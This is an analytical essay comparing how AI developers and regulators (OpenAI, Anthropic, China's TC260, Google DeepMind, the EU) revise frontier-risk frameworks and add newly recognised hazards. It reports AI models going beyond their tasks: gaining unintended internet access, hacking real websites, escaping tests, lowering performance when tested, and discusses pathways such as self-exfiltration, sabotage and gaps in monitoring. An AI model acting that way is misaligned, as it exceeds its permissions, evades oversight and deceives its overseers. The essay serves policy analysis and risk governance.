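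OpenAI had a case for acting first and revising its framework later, since it was still learning what had gone wrong and a framework rewritten in August might have been out of date by November. American nuclear regulators can likewise order an urgent change and document their reasons afterwards. But the delay makes it harder to hold OpenAI to its promises, which are now spread across a framework that predates the breach and a series of later statements. The framework has a procedure for changing its own text, but it is unclear whether this applies to a policy on the company's website.

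In its August statements, OpenAI acknowledges that future incidents may not resemble this one, and it plans to develop general techniques against unforeseen kinds of misbehaviour. The statements do not bring back the 2023 search for unknown hazards. OpenAI is also writing clearer rules about when staff must report a concern and who can stop a run. These rules would have been useful in May, when a warning did not reach the people who needed it. The monthly report from 2023 might have brought that warning to the company's leaders, although OpenAI had designed it for new categories of risk, not individual incidents.

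It is disputed who would now run such a search. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and divided its work by subject among senior staff in other teams. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The newspaper has not withdrawn its report. Even if the report is right, the change came after the breach and cannot have caused it. OpenAI's spokesperson said the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. Those are the three tracked categories, and the spokesperson did not mention anyone whose job is to look for hazards outside them.

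## Anthropic's scaling policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, a few months before OpenAI's framework, and had revised it eight times by July 2026. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy as an attempt to handle risks that are absent when a company writes its rules but could emerge quickly. In 2023, language models were little more than chat programs. They can now browse the web, run code and operate computers, and each ability brought new risks. Anthropic logs every revision, so outsiders can check how its promises have changed.

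### Nine versions in three years

Version 1.0 of the policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. When a model reached certain abilities, Anthropic would apply the next level's safeguards, or pause if it couldn't. The policy described the second and third levels in detail and left the later ones largely undefined, but Anthropic promised to define the tests for each level by the time it had models at the level below.

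The table of later changes combines the change log in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) with *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an account of version 3.0 by Williams and Freund, researchers at the think tank GovAI. Anthropic does not use the labels in the last column.

| Version | Main changes | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Adds a threshold for models that significantly advance AI research | Expansion |
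| | Replaces fixed tests with an argument that a model is far from every threshold | Correction |
| | Turns the threshold for self-replication into a checkpoint that prompts more testing | Loosening |
| | Requires full testing every six months, not every three | Loosening |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | Adds a weapons threshold for help to state programmes and splits the AI research threshold in two | Refinement |
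| | Drops the promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Loosening |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | Widens the group of insiders that security need not stop | Loosening |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Adds sabotage by AI systems | Expansion |
| | Separates novel chemical and biological weapons from known ones | Refinement |
| | Drops the pause commitment, the lower AI research threshold, nuclear and radiological weapons, and references to hacking | Loosening |
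| 3.1 (April 2026) | Explains what "doubling" AI progress means | Correction |
| 3.2 (April 2026) | Lets a company trust request outside reviews | Tightening |
| 3.3 (May 2026) | Rewrites the threshold for novel weapons | Correction |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Rules out one way of meeting the AI research threshold | Correction |

Some of the corrections also loosened the policy. Suppose AI progress would have fallen to half its old pace without help from AI, and that help restored the old pace. AI would have doubled the speed of progress, but the threshold in version 3.4 would not be met. Anthropic reasons that the trend would probably continue rather than accelerate. That is true only if whatever was slowing progress persists. If the cause was a temporary chip shortage, progress would accelerate once the shortage ended.

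The weapons threshold became narrower in one respect and broader in another. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covered any significant help to a capable team whose weapon could do damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. The newer text covers only a model that can replace one of the few hundred specialists such a team would otherwise have to recruit, but the damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, worries that considering only whether a model can replace a specialist neglects other ways it could help.

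Anthropic loosened its policy twice at times that invite suspicion. One case was version 2.2, which relaxed the security standard in the same month that Anthropic first had to apply it. Anthropic explained that stolen models were not the main danger at that level, because a technique for bypassing the safeguards would reach far more people. That may be right, but when a company relaxes a standard just before it takes effect, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is correcting a mistake or making compliance easier.

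The other case concerns the lower of the two AI research thresholds, which a model would meet if it could do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not met the threshold, but said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Version 3.0 dropped the threshold two weeks later. If a model had met it, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own, though it published a report on that risk anyway.

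The report also shows that Anthropic was already writing about sabotage when version 3.0 of the policy added it to the list, so an addition to the list is not necessarily a hazard that someone has just thought of. In the log, Anthropic does not attribute any of the changes to a hazard that nobody had imagined.

Version 2.1 of the policy came closest to scheduling a search for new kinds of hazard, because it committed Anthropic to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever the company moved to a stricter set of safeguards. Version 3.4 has no such commitment.

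### What replaced the promise to pause

Version 3.0 separated the old promises into what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, and what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep the risk low. A table lists both for each threshold, covering four hazards: known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research.

The gap between what Anthropic plans to do itself and what it recommends for the industry can be large. For novel weapons, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as those it already had, applied to more kinds of request. It recommends that the industry make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to misuse or steal a model. This would probably require security close to the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND, which is aimed at state-backed attackers.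 Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own.

Two kinds of document are meant to keep pressure on Anthropic. In the first, a Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic sets public goals and grades itself on them, but does not treat them as hard commitments. In April it reported that it had met one goal, to launch ambitious research projects on security, and replaced it with more detailed ones. Anthropic publishes the second document, a Risk Report, every three to six months. There it must assess the danger that its models, including some it uses only internally, still pose with safeguards in place, and explain why the benefits justify that danger.

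The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report. If they rely heavily on the argument that competitors' models make Anthropic's contribution to the risk small, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint board members, must also approve the report. Outside review is required if the trust requests it, or if a report covers a model that crosses the AI research threshold and Anthropic has removed information that a safety researcher would need to judge it.

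Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, though it decides for itself whether the evidence for either is good enough. The first is when it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. The promise therefore gives the least protection in a close race with careless rivals, when the temptation to neglect safety is greatest.

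### The dispute over hard commitments

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end. Second, governments had acted slowly and US politics had turned towards competitiveness. Third, a single company might be unable to meet the higher standards. RAND had called the fifth of its security levels "currently not possible".

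The main argument for the rewrite was that if a careful company pauses and others don't, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Karnofsky, who helped develop if-then commitments in 2023, led the rewrite, which weakened them. According to Williams and Freund, he defended the rewrite by stressing how much work even the existing protections had taken and arguing that sufficient regulation "isn't looking likely". He acknowledged that dropping the implied promise to pause was the biggest change.

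Williams and Freund also describe the argument that a policy with milder consequences might produce more honest reports about danger. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, which gave Anthropic a reason not to declare it.

Their own first reaction was rather negative but later softened. They compare three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, at the risk of falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used an existing escape clause, which would have tempted it to play down how much its models added to the risk. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which is the option they prefer. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they value the new reports, especially those on internal models.

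They still think the rewrite makes the release of a model with unacceptable risks more likely. If a company admits high risk in a report and justifies a release anyway, the report will not cause the alarm that a pause would. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks, and some might use Anthropic's example to weaken theirs without adding anything in return. Anthropic could also have promised a minimum budget for its safety goals, or board approval for the most capable models, without giving up much.

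The critics' complaint is partly about trust, because many people had taken the promise to pause as binding and Anthropic did not correct them. Thezvi argues that a company should honour a threshold even when it thinks a particular case should not count, because that is the purpose of committing in advance. Thezvi accepts that rules must sometimes be loosened, but wants a much higher bar for doing so, especially when a rule is about to apply.

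Williams and Freund's argument for honesty is persuasive only if the alternative was a promise that Anthropic would have broken. They thought Anthropic would have broken it, but nobody could test this because Anthropic changed the policy before it had to choose whether to keep the promise. Anthropic wrote that the race it feared had "not yet arisen".

### A hazard or the competition?

Most of the 3.0 rewrite was a response to competition, politics and the difficulty of measurement. New thinking about hazards may explain the sabotage row and the division of chemical and biological weapons, but neither change required Anthropic to drop its promise to pause.

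Anthropic had also foreseen competition. Version 1.0 allowed it to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0 extended this to any developer that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, in which case Anthropic would have had to make a serious effort to persuade the US government to act. Anthropic had recognised from the start that the strictest safeguards would probably need government help, and hoped it would come in time.

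In the terms used for Alice and the crazy driver, Anthropic had misjudged the probabilities of several possibilities it already knew about, rather than thought of a new one. That can still justify a new promise, but Anthropic should justify it by explaining what it would have promised in 2023 with better estimates. The escape clause in version 2.0 is one answer, since Anthropic wrote it with careless competitors in mind. Under that clause, the strict safeguards applied until a competitor's conduct gave grounds for relaxing them, whereas the new policy starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them only if competitors strengthen theirs or Anthropic has a clear lead.

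The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. A rule that applied only to loosening the policy would need an independent reviewer, and none of these parties is one.

### Mythos Preview and the missing row

In April 2026, six weeks after the rewrite, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was far better than earlier models at finding flaws in software. The threshold table had no row for hacking, so the improvement crossed no threshold. Any limits Anthropic placed on the model because of its hacking ability were voluntary.

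Anthropic had already considered the hazard. Earlier versions of its policy listed cyber operations under "active assessment" without setting a threshold, and version 3.0 removed the reference without explanation. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may have come to think hacking was unlikely to cause a catastrophe, a word the policy uses only for harms such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. OpenAI tracked cybersecurity and set a lower bar for severe harm, which is why its Astra model later crossed a threshold when Anthropic's Mythos Preview had not.

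Mythos Preview was therefore a reason to revise an old estimate, and a good test of whether the policy requires such revisions. Version 3.4 requires each Risk Report to state the criteria Anthropic uses to choose which catastrophic risks it assesses, and to cover at least those in the table. But it does not require a threshold for every hazard that meets the criteria, and it neither sets a date for checking for such hazards nor makes anyone responsible for finding them. Anthropic revised the policy three times between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the end of July without adding a row for hacking to the table.

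Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the new policy, shows how such criteria work. It gives sabotage priority because sabotage could do nearly as much harm as the worst risks, and that harm is at least plausible once models match human research scientists. Anthropic also expects work on sabotage to provide early experience with later problems. These reasons are sensible, but an outsider could not use them to prove that Anthropic had wrongly left out a risk.

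A numerical criterion could do that. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company must add to its list any hazard with an expected loss above 1 a year. It estimates the yearly chance of a hacking catastrophe at 0.1% and the loss at 500, so the expected loss is 0.5 and hacking stays off the list. If a new model raises the chance to 0.3%, the expected loss becomes 1.5, and the company has to add hacking or defend a different estimate. The criterion would still miss a hazard that nobody has thought of, since there would be no estimate to revise.

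The rules on updates between Risk Reports leave another gap. Anthropic must publish an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. For a model it uses only internally, it must do so only if the model significantly raises the risk from misalignment (pursuing goals its developers did not intend) or automated research. An internal model whose only new danger was its hacking ability would not require an analysis. Version 3.4 also reduced the number of people likely to notice an omission. Anthropic must now show the complete report to at least 200 employees, whereas previously all staff with ordinary clearance could read it.

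Anthropic published a separate assessment, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), of whether Mythos Preview might act against its developers' intentions. Three days later, it corrected the document to make clear that certain passages concerned only failures similar to those it had found in the model, "not all future alignment risks". The correction is useful because it stops readers from mistaking a finding about known failures for one about unknown failures.

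### The claim that the threat modelling is sufficient

Anthropic's second Risk Report, published on August 14, again had no chapter, rating or threshold for hacking, although hacking was the reason for most of what had changed, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic raised its rating for catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" after incidents in its own hacking tests. Thezvi writes that models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in one evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found this only when OpenAI's breach prompted it to review its old tests.

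Counting these incidents under misalignment makes sense because the models had gone beyond their task. But the misalignment rating covers only what a model might do by itself. A separate row would measure how much damage a criminal could do with a model that hacks only when asked.

The misalignment chapter divides the risk into three parts: misalignment Anthropic knows about, unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour widely, and unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. For each part, the expected loss is the probability of the misalignment, times the harm it would do, times the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. The second and third parts together form a catch-all for unknown misalignment, and the formula provides a way to estimate the expected loss from it.

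To estimate how much harm the safeguards would prevent, Anthropic has to know what the model might do. It considers eight pathways, including the model undermining safety research, poisoning the training data of later models, and copying itself out of the company. Part of Anthropic's case that safeguards would stop the harm depends on its seventh claim, "Threat modeling is sufficient".

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the probability of unknown misalignment is 1%, the harm is 500, and safeguards miss 2% of that harm. The expected loss is 0.01 × 500 × 0.02, or 0.1. If a tenth of the harm would come through a ninth pathway that nobody monitors, the safeguards miss all of that tenth and 2% of the rest, or 11.8% of the total. The expected loss is then 0.59, almost six times as high.

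Thezvi rejects the seventh claim with an analogy from machine learning, where researchers test a model on examples they kept out of its training. Anthropic designed its defences with eight dangers in mind, so those eight are not representative of whatever surprises it next, and the defences' success against them does not show how well they would work against a ninth. This is a strong objection to treating the list as complete, but it does not show that a ninth pathway is likely.

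Anthropic seems to have allowed for some of this doubt. According to thezvi, Anthropic's claims implied a "very low" risk, but it chose "low" because its uncertainty had grown. This adds a safety margin, much as a catch-all does. But without numbers, nobody can tell how large the margin is or whether it would have changed any decision.

A listed hazard can also lack a working safeguard. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports another disclosure in August, that the filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on those chats for eleven months, until April 2026. Anthropic had listed the hazard and built the safeguard, but had not noticed that it was off.

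Outside reviewers had limited means of finding such gaps. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for the evaluation group METR, with only Anthropic's internal version of the report to work from. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

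### A threshold met on expectation

METR's sharpest criticism was about automated research. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about that risk. METR's review of the August report focused on whether Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

Under version 3.4, one way to meet the threshold is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving at twice the rate they would without significant help from AI, if automation is plausibly a substantial cause. The rate must also be twice the fastest that Anthropic sustained before it had such help. If the effective computing power behind a model normally grows 9-fold in a year, at the doubled rate it would grow 81-fold, as much as in two normal years.

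Version 3.1 had specified that this meant doubling overall progress, not researchers' productivity, which is much easier to double. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from larger training runs as well as better methods, so methods would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods takes labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. In Cotra's rough model, the increase is about tenfold once the easier discoveries have been made.

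In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators. If that estimate had a symmetrical error with a standard deviation of 0.3, a figure invented for illustration, the chance that the true value was above two would be about 46%, which "not yet" describes poorly.

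METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, is based on the same investigation, for which Anthropic gave METR the private report and extensive other unpublished data. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part, reads the assessment as showing that capabilities had improved about twice as fast over the past year as in the year before, and that AI was causing most of the speedup by the end. She concludes that Anthropic had already met the threshold. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster, so outsiders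 have to take METR's judgement largely on trust.

The August wording also weakens the argument that reports are franker when the consequences are milder. Crossing the threshold no longer carried the risk of a pause, yet the public version still sounded more certain than the private one. The remaining consequences, such as compulsory outside review, may have made Anthropic cautious about declaring that the threshold had been crossed, though nothing published shows that this was the reason.

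In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A threshold that a forecast can trigger gives a company time to prepare. But the basis Anthropic chose also protects its August statement, which would look mistaken if the company's observations in July had already been enough to meet the threshold.

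The declaration did not require Anthropic to stop. Besides the outside reviews, the policy called for work Anthropic had already planned, such as keeping central records of AI development and searching them for signs of trouble.

On November 30, chief executive Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Version 3.1 had confirmed that Anthropic was free to pause whenever it saw fit, and it appears to have used that freedom here. The delay is believable because it sets Anthropic back, but Anthropic can end it at any time.

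Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving AI capabilities. This gives staff time to notice a danger that is not on any list of hazards. Two weeks may be too short, given that Anthropic took eleven months to discover that its filters were off.

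## Two risk lists that were rewritten: China's national framework and Google DeepMind's

Hacking stayed off Anthropic's table because nobody was required to add it. China's national AI Safety Governance Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework have each gained entries over several editions. Comparing the editions shows when a hazard was added, which may be long after someone first thought of it.

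### Three Chinese editions

The Chinese list comes from National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), a standards body. TC260 released *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* on September 9, 2024, a second edition on September 15, 2025, and *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* on September 14, 2026. Companies don't have to follow the framework. But regulators may use it as a benchmark, according to Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

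The 2024 edition had two broad classes of risk, according to the China Media Project. Inherent risks come from the technology itself, and application risks come from how people use it. The 2026 edition has a third class, derivative risks, which covers wider effects on society. Wen credits the second edition with adding it. The second edition also introduced principles for grading risks, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) explains that it also paid more attention to weapons, the abuse of open-source models and the effect on jobs. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* attributes the quick revision to a year in which models turned into agents and small open models made AI easier to obtain.

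Some of the hazards in the third class, derivative risks, are not new. TC260 had already considered in 2024 that AI might try to seize control from humans, and it has now moved escape from human control into this class. Commentators also disagree on how many classes there were at first, since Geopolitechs describes derivative risks as part of the 2024 edition.

The table compares the 2024 entries on models and algorithms, as the consultancy Asia Growth Partners summarises them, with the 2026 entries.

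| 2024 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Poor interpretability | Poor interpretability | Kept |
| Bias and discrimination | Bias and discrimination | Kept |
| Weak robustness | Weak robustness | Kept |
| Unreliable output | Hallucinated output | Renamed |
| Adversarial attacks | Injection attacks, including tampering with a model's weights | Merged |
| Theft and tampering | | |
| None | Unreliable safety mechanisms | Added |
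| None | Behaviour that departs from expectations | Added |

The revision added two entries and removed one, so the list grew from six to seven. It still covers every earlier hazard, because the theft of a model's weights now comes under computing infrastructure. Comparing only the totals would show one addition instead of two.

### Agents, loss of control and self-acceleration

The 2026 edition has a separate group of entries for AI agents. An agent may have too much access, have its credentials stolen, misunderstand its task, call a tool that an attacker has tampered with, or act on a corrupted memory. TC260 also added an appendix of about nine pages on managing these risks. A second group of entries covers robots and other AI with a physical body.

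None of the four agent entries covers several agents acting together, although sharing between copies was the part of OpenAI's breach most likely to be new. TC260 does describe group failures among robots, in which one faulty machine or a flaw in their coordination could set off a chain of accidents. Agents that only use software could fail in the same way.

Loss of control now appears in all three classes of risk. The inherent risks include a model that takes system permissions without authorisation, deceives its testers or refuses instructions. The application risks include an agent that starts a cyberattack by itself while pursuing a legitimate task. The derivative risks include the more general danger of AI escaping human control.

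This is reasonable for a checklist, since different people may be responsible for the model, the agent and the wider consequences. But the three entries don't form a state space, because one event can belong to all of them. If a company gave a breakout a probability of 2% and entered it in two rows, it would count the breakout as 4%. To apply reverse Bayesianism to the Chinese list, a company would first have to rewrite the entries so that no event belonged to more than one.

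TC260 also devotes the last of its five principles to preventing loss of control. The English copy of the 2024 edition, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, has only four principles, the last on international cooperation. The current wording of the fifth closely follows a speech by President Xi Jinping in July 2026. As translated in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), Xi called for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and TC260 lists the same four measures in the same order.

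TC260 warns in the preface that AI has begun to show a self-accelerating trend, in which models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. It says people should watch whether the trend's speed and direction go beyond what they can foresee and control. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, discusses the warning alongside recent cases of agents escaping from tests. The preface sets no threshold at which anyone must act, whereas Anthropic sets one at twice the normal rate of progress. But Chinese researchers have started to test for related dangers. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, treats uncontrolled AI research as one of five areas of risk and examines how agents can go wrong as they evolve.

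### Grades that follow the application

TC260's principles call for grading risks by the setting in which people use the AI, how intelligent it is, and how widely people use it. Regulators and companies then match their measures to the grade. Sheehan and Singer describe the second edition's grading scheme as a rubric for sector regulators.

Adding a hazard to the list does not change an AI system's setting, intelligence or scale. Suppose a regulator used an invented scheme that scores each from 1 to 3 and adds them up. A shopping assistant with millions of users gets 1 for setting, 1 for intelligence and 3 for scale, a total of 5. If researchers then discover that such models can pass hidden preferences to one another, the total is still 5. If the shop lets the assistant plan and make purchases by itself, its intelligence score might rise to 3 and the total to 7.

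The scheme therefore responds to a jump in capability before anyone has named the hazard that comes with it, much as a catch-all would. It works poorly when the hazard was already there but nobody had noticed it. A regulator would then have to raise the grade for some other reason.

Companies may also try to get a lower grade. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, an Oxford-led survey by Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), warns that developers can exploit the definitions in a classification scheme to reduce their obligations. The shop, for example, could split its assistant into ten products, each with a tenth of the users. A regulator could prevent this by measuring scale across every product built on the same model.

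Li Yangchun, an official at one of the institutes that drafted the 2026 edition, says that testers should keep adjusting what they test and in which settings as the technology changes. CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) also quotes Li on combining companies' own assessments with outside verification and spot checks by regulators. An official from the internet regulator's technical centre told the same reporters that routine professional tests for contaminated training data were still badly needed. Poisoned training data was on the list in 2024, so a hazard can be listed for two years and still lack adequate tests.

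### Google DeepMind adds manipulation

Google DeepMind's framework uses Critical Capability Levels, which are capability thresholds for severe harm. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced the third edition in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* on September 22, 2025. That edition added a level for harmful manipulation.

A model reaches this level if people could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts", likely causing additional expected harm at a severe scale. The announcement contains no numbers for any of these criteria. Flynn and colleagues cite the company's own research on how generative AI manipulates people, and how to evaluate this, as evidence for the new category. They report no incident and no model close to the level, and say the company will keep investing in ways to measure the risk.

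OpenAI had removed persuasion from its framework five months earlier because it didn't meet the five tests for a tracked category. The two companies were considering much the same hazard and probably much the same published research, but they decided differently, at least partly because they had different rules for adding a hazard. OpenAI required a hazard to be measurable and its harm to be immediate or impossible to remedy, whereas Google DeepMind was willing to list manipulation while it was still learning to measure it.

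The wording makes it hard for a tester to know how to account for the number of users. Suppose a model persuades three in every thousand users to make a harmful decision they would not otherwise have made. That is 300 people if the model has 100,000 users, and 300,000 if it has 100 million. The model's ability and its small effect on the average user are the same in both cases, but the expected harm is a thousand times greater in the second. Google DeepMind would have to decide whether "substantially" describes the change in each person or in the whole population, and then estimate how many people will use the model.

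However, because Google DeepMind's definition includes expected harm, it at least requires somebody to consider the setting and the consequences. Ziosi and colleagues criticise most capability thresholds for capturing only the possibility of harm and leaving out circumstances that affect how likely it is.

It also covers only misuse, so it would not apply to a chatbot that worsened a user's delusions by being agreeable. TC260's list is broader on this point. Its entry on robots that provide companionship or care includes emotional dependence and manipulation caused by human-like design, even when no user is malicious.

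On April 17, 2026, version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas to help the company notice less extreme risks sooner. This is close to a refinement, because it separates moderate harm from severe harm. In the running example, the company could split its 7% for misuse into a 6% chance of losing 30 and a 1% chance of losing 170. The expected loss stays at 3.5, but the company can now act when it sees moderate harm, before it has seen severe harm.

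### From first description to listing

OpenAI first listed persuasion as a risk in December 2023. Google DeepMind added manipulation 21 months later, by which time OpenAI had dropped persuasion. Manipulation was the kind of unforeseen hazard that others had already described but the rules had left out. The true delay is longer than 21 months, since people worried about persuasive machines before any company had a framework.

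China's list has sometimes followed events more quickly. TC260 describes models that broke out of a test and attacked real systems to improve their scores. This matches what OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, about eight weeks before the third edition, although TC260 does not name the company. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* reports that the government had published a separate policy on agents on May 8, four months before the third edition. A Chinese standards body had also published a 90-page report identifying 11 threats from agents, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

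These intervals depend on where one starts counting. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good described machines that design better machines, 61 years before TC260's warning about self-acceleration. Few people would say a regulator should have acted in 1966. A long delay is a failure only if there was enough evidence to justify listing the risk earlier, which can't be judged from the dates alone.

A hazard's priority can also change while it stays on the list. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry, ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority in late 2025, then added deception and loss of control to its safety benchmark in February 2026. TC260 had already listed loss of control before either event, so comparing lists would not reveal the change.

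It is unclear who can propose entries to either list. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, as guiding the third edition. Two institutes helped draft it, along with other research bodies and companies. ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a discussion with Sheehan and the former White House official Julian Gewirtz, describes an informal route in which groups inside China raise a risk and try to win leaders' attention. Google DeepMind says it will draw on new research, stakeholder input and its own experience. Neither announcement commits anyone to answer outside proposals or to publish rejected ones.

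### Checking the old entries

Adding a new risk to a list should prompt a review of the older entries, and Google DeepMind has made one change of this kind. Its framework already had capability levels for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, partly because people might misuse them. In the third edition, the company recognised that a model with the same abilities might also act without direction, and that developers would probably build such models into their own work. It therefore extended its safety reviews, previously required before an external launch, to large internal deployments of these models.

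Flynn and colleagues don't describe a similar check after the addition of manipulation. They say the company "sharpened" its definitions of critical levels in the same edition, but to identify the threats that need the strictest treatment. By the test proposed earlier for reopening old estimates, the company should recheck any safety argument that depends on employees judging a model's explanations, because a manipulative model might persuade them. It should also recheck estimates of hacking risk based only on a model's ability to write code, since attackers often get in by deceiving staff. It would not need to recheck a laboratory test of whether a model's instructions for growing a virus work.

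According to TC260's new entry on unexpected behaviour, some models lower their performance when they detect a test. This puts in doubt any older entry whose grade relied on such tests. The five principles call for continuous improvement, but they don't include an instruction to revisit existing grades when the list grows.

Ziosi and colleagues find gaps at an earlier stage, when organisations decide which hazards to look for. Methods for anticipating misuse are immature, partly because what a model can do depends on its prompts and the tools connected to it. Most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically. There is also no standard way to record which outside components a system relies on, so hazards that arise where components interact can be missed. Existing standards add to the difficulty because they treat scope and objectives as early decisions but also recommend that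 organisations keep revising them. The survey describes these problems but doesn't propose solutions, and it leaves monitoring and review for later work.

One problem it identifies is especially awkward for newly discovered hazards. Many AI companies judge a model by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to a baseline such as the previous model. If each model may be 10% riskier than the last, the risk can more than double after eight models, even though each one passed. The baseline may also already contain a hazard that nobody has noticed. If the old and new models both have a 1% chance of causing the third hazard, the marginal risk is zero, so both would pass. After a discovery, a company should therefore recalculate the baseline's risk too, or compare the new model with no release at all.

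Older industries can avoid this with a fixed limit on risk. Ziosi and colleagues report that British nuclear regulation treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Suppose an AI company adopted 1 in 10,000 as its limit for all severe harms together, and its listed hazards already came to 0.8 in 10,000. A new hazard of 0.3 in 10,000 would bring the total to 1.1, so the company would have to reduce one of the risks or hold the model back. With separate capability thresholds, the company wouldn't face this choice, because each hazard can stay below its own threshold while the total grows. But a combined limit needs probabilities that AI companies rarely publish and often can't estimate well.

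Even without probabilities, the editors of a list could publish a short record with each change. It would give the earliest description they found of the hazard, who proposed the entry and when, and whether the entry was new, split, merged or moved. It would also list the older entries they checked and what they decided about each. They could keep a public list of rejected and pending proposals, showing when each hazard was proposed. Outsiders could then measure how long a proposal took to be listed, and see whether an unchanged entry had been reviewed.

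## How EU and Californian law can take in a new kind of risk

TC260's list is voluntary, and Google DeepMind can rewrite its own. A law can force a company to deal with a new hazard, but only once somebody has established that the law covers it. The European Union describes in broad terms the risks that developers of advanced models must manage, and leaves officials and developers to work out which hazards those terms cover. California's law, by contrast, covers only three named kinds of dangerous behaviour by a model.

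### An open definition

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) applies its strictest rules to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can add others. The developer must assess and reduce these risks, test the model by trying to make it misbehave, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft.

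A risk is systemic if it meets three conditions. It must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because these models reach many people or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread widely through the products that other companies build on these models.

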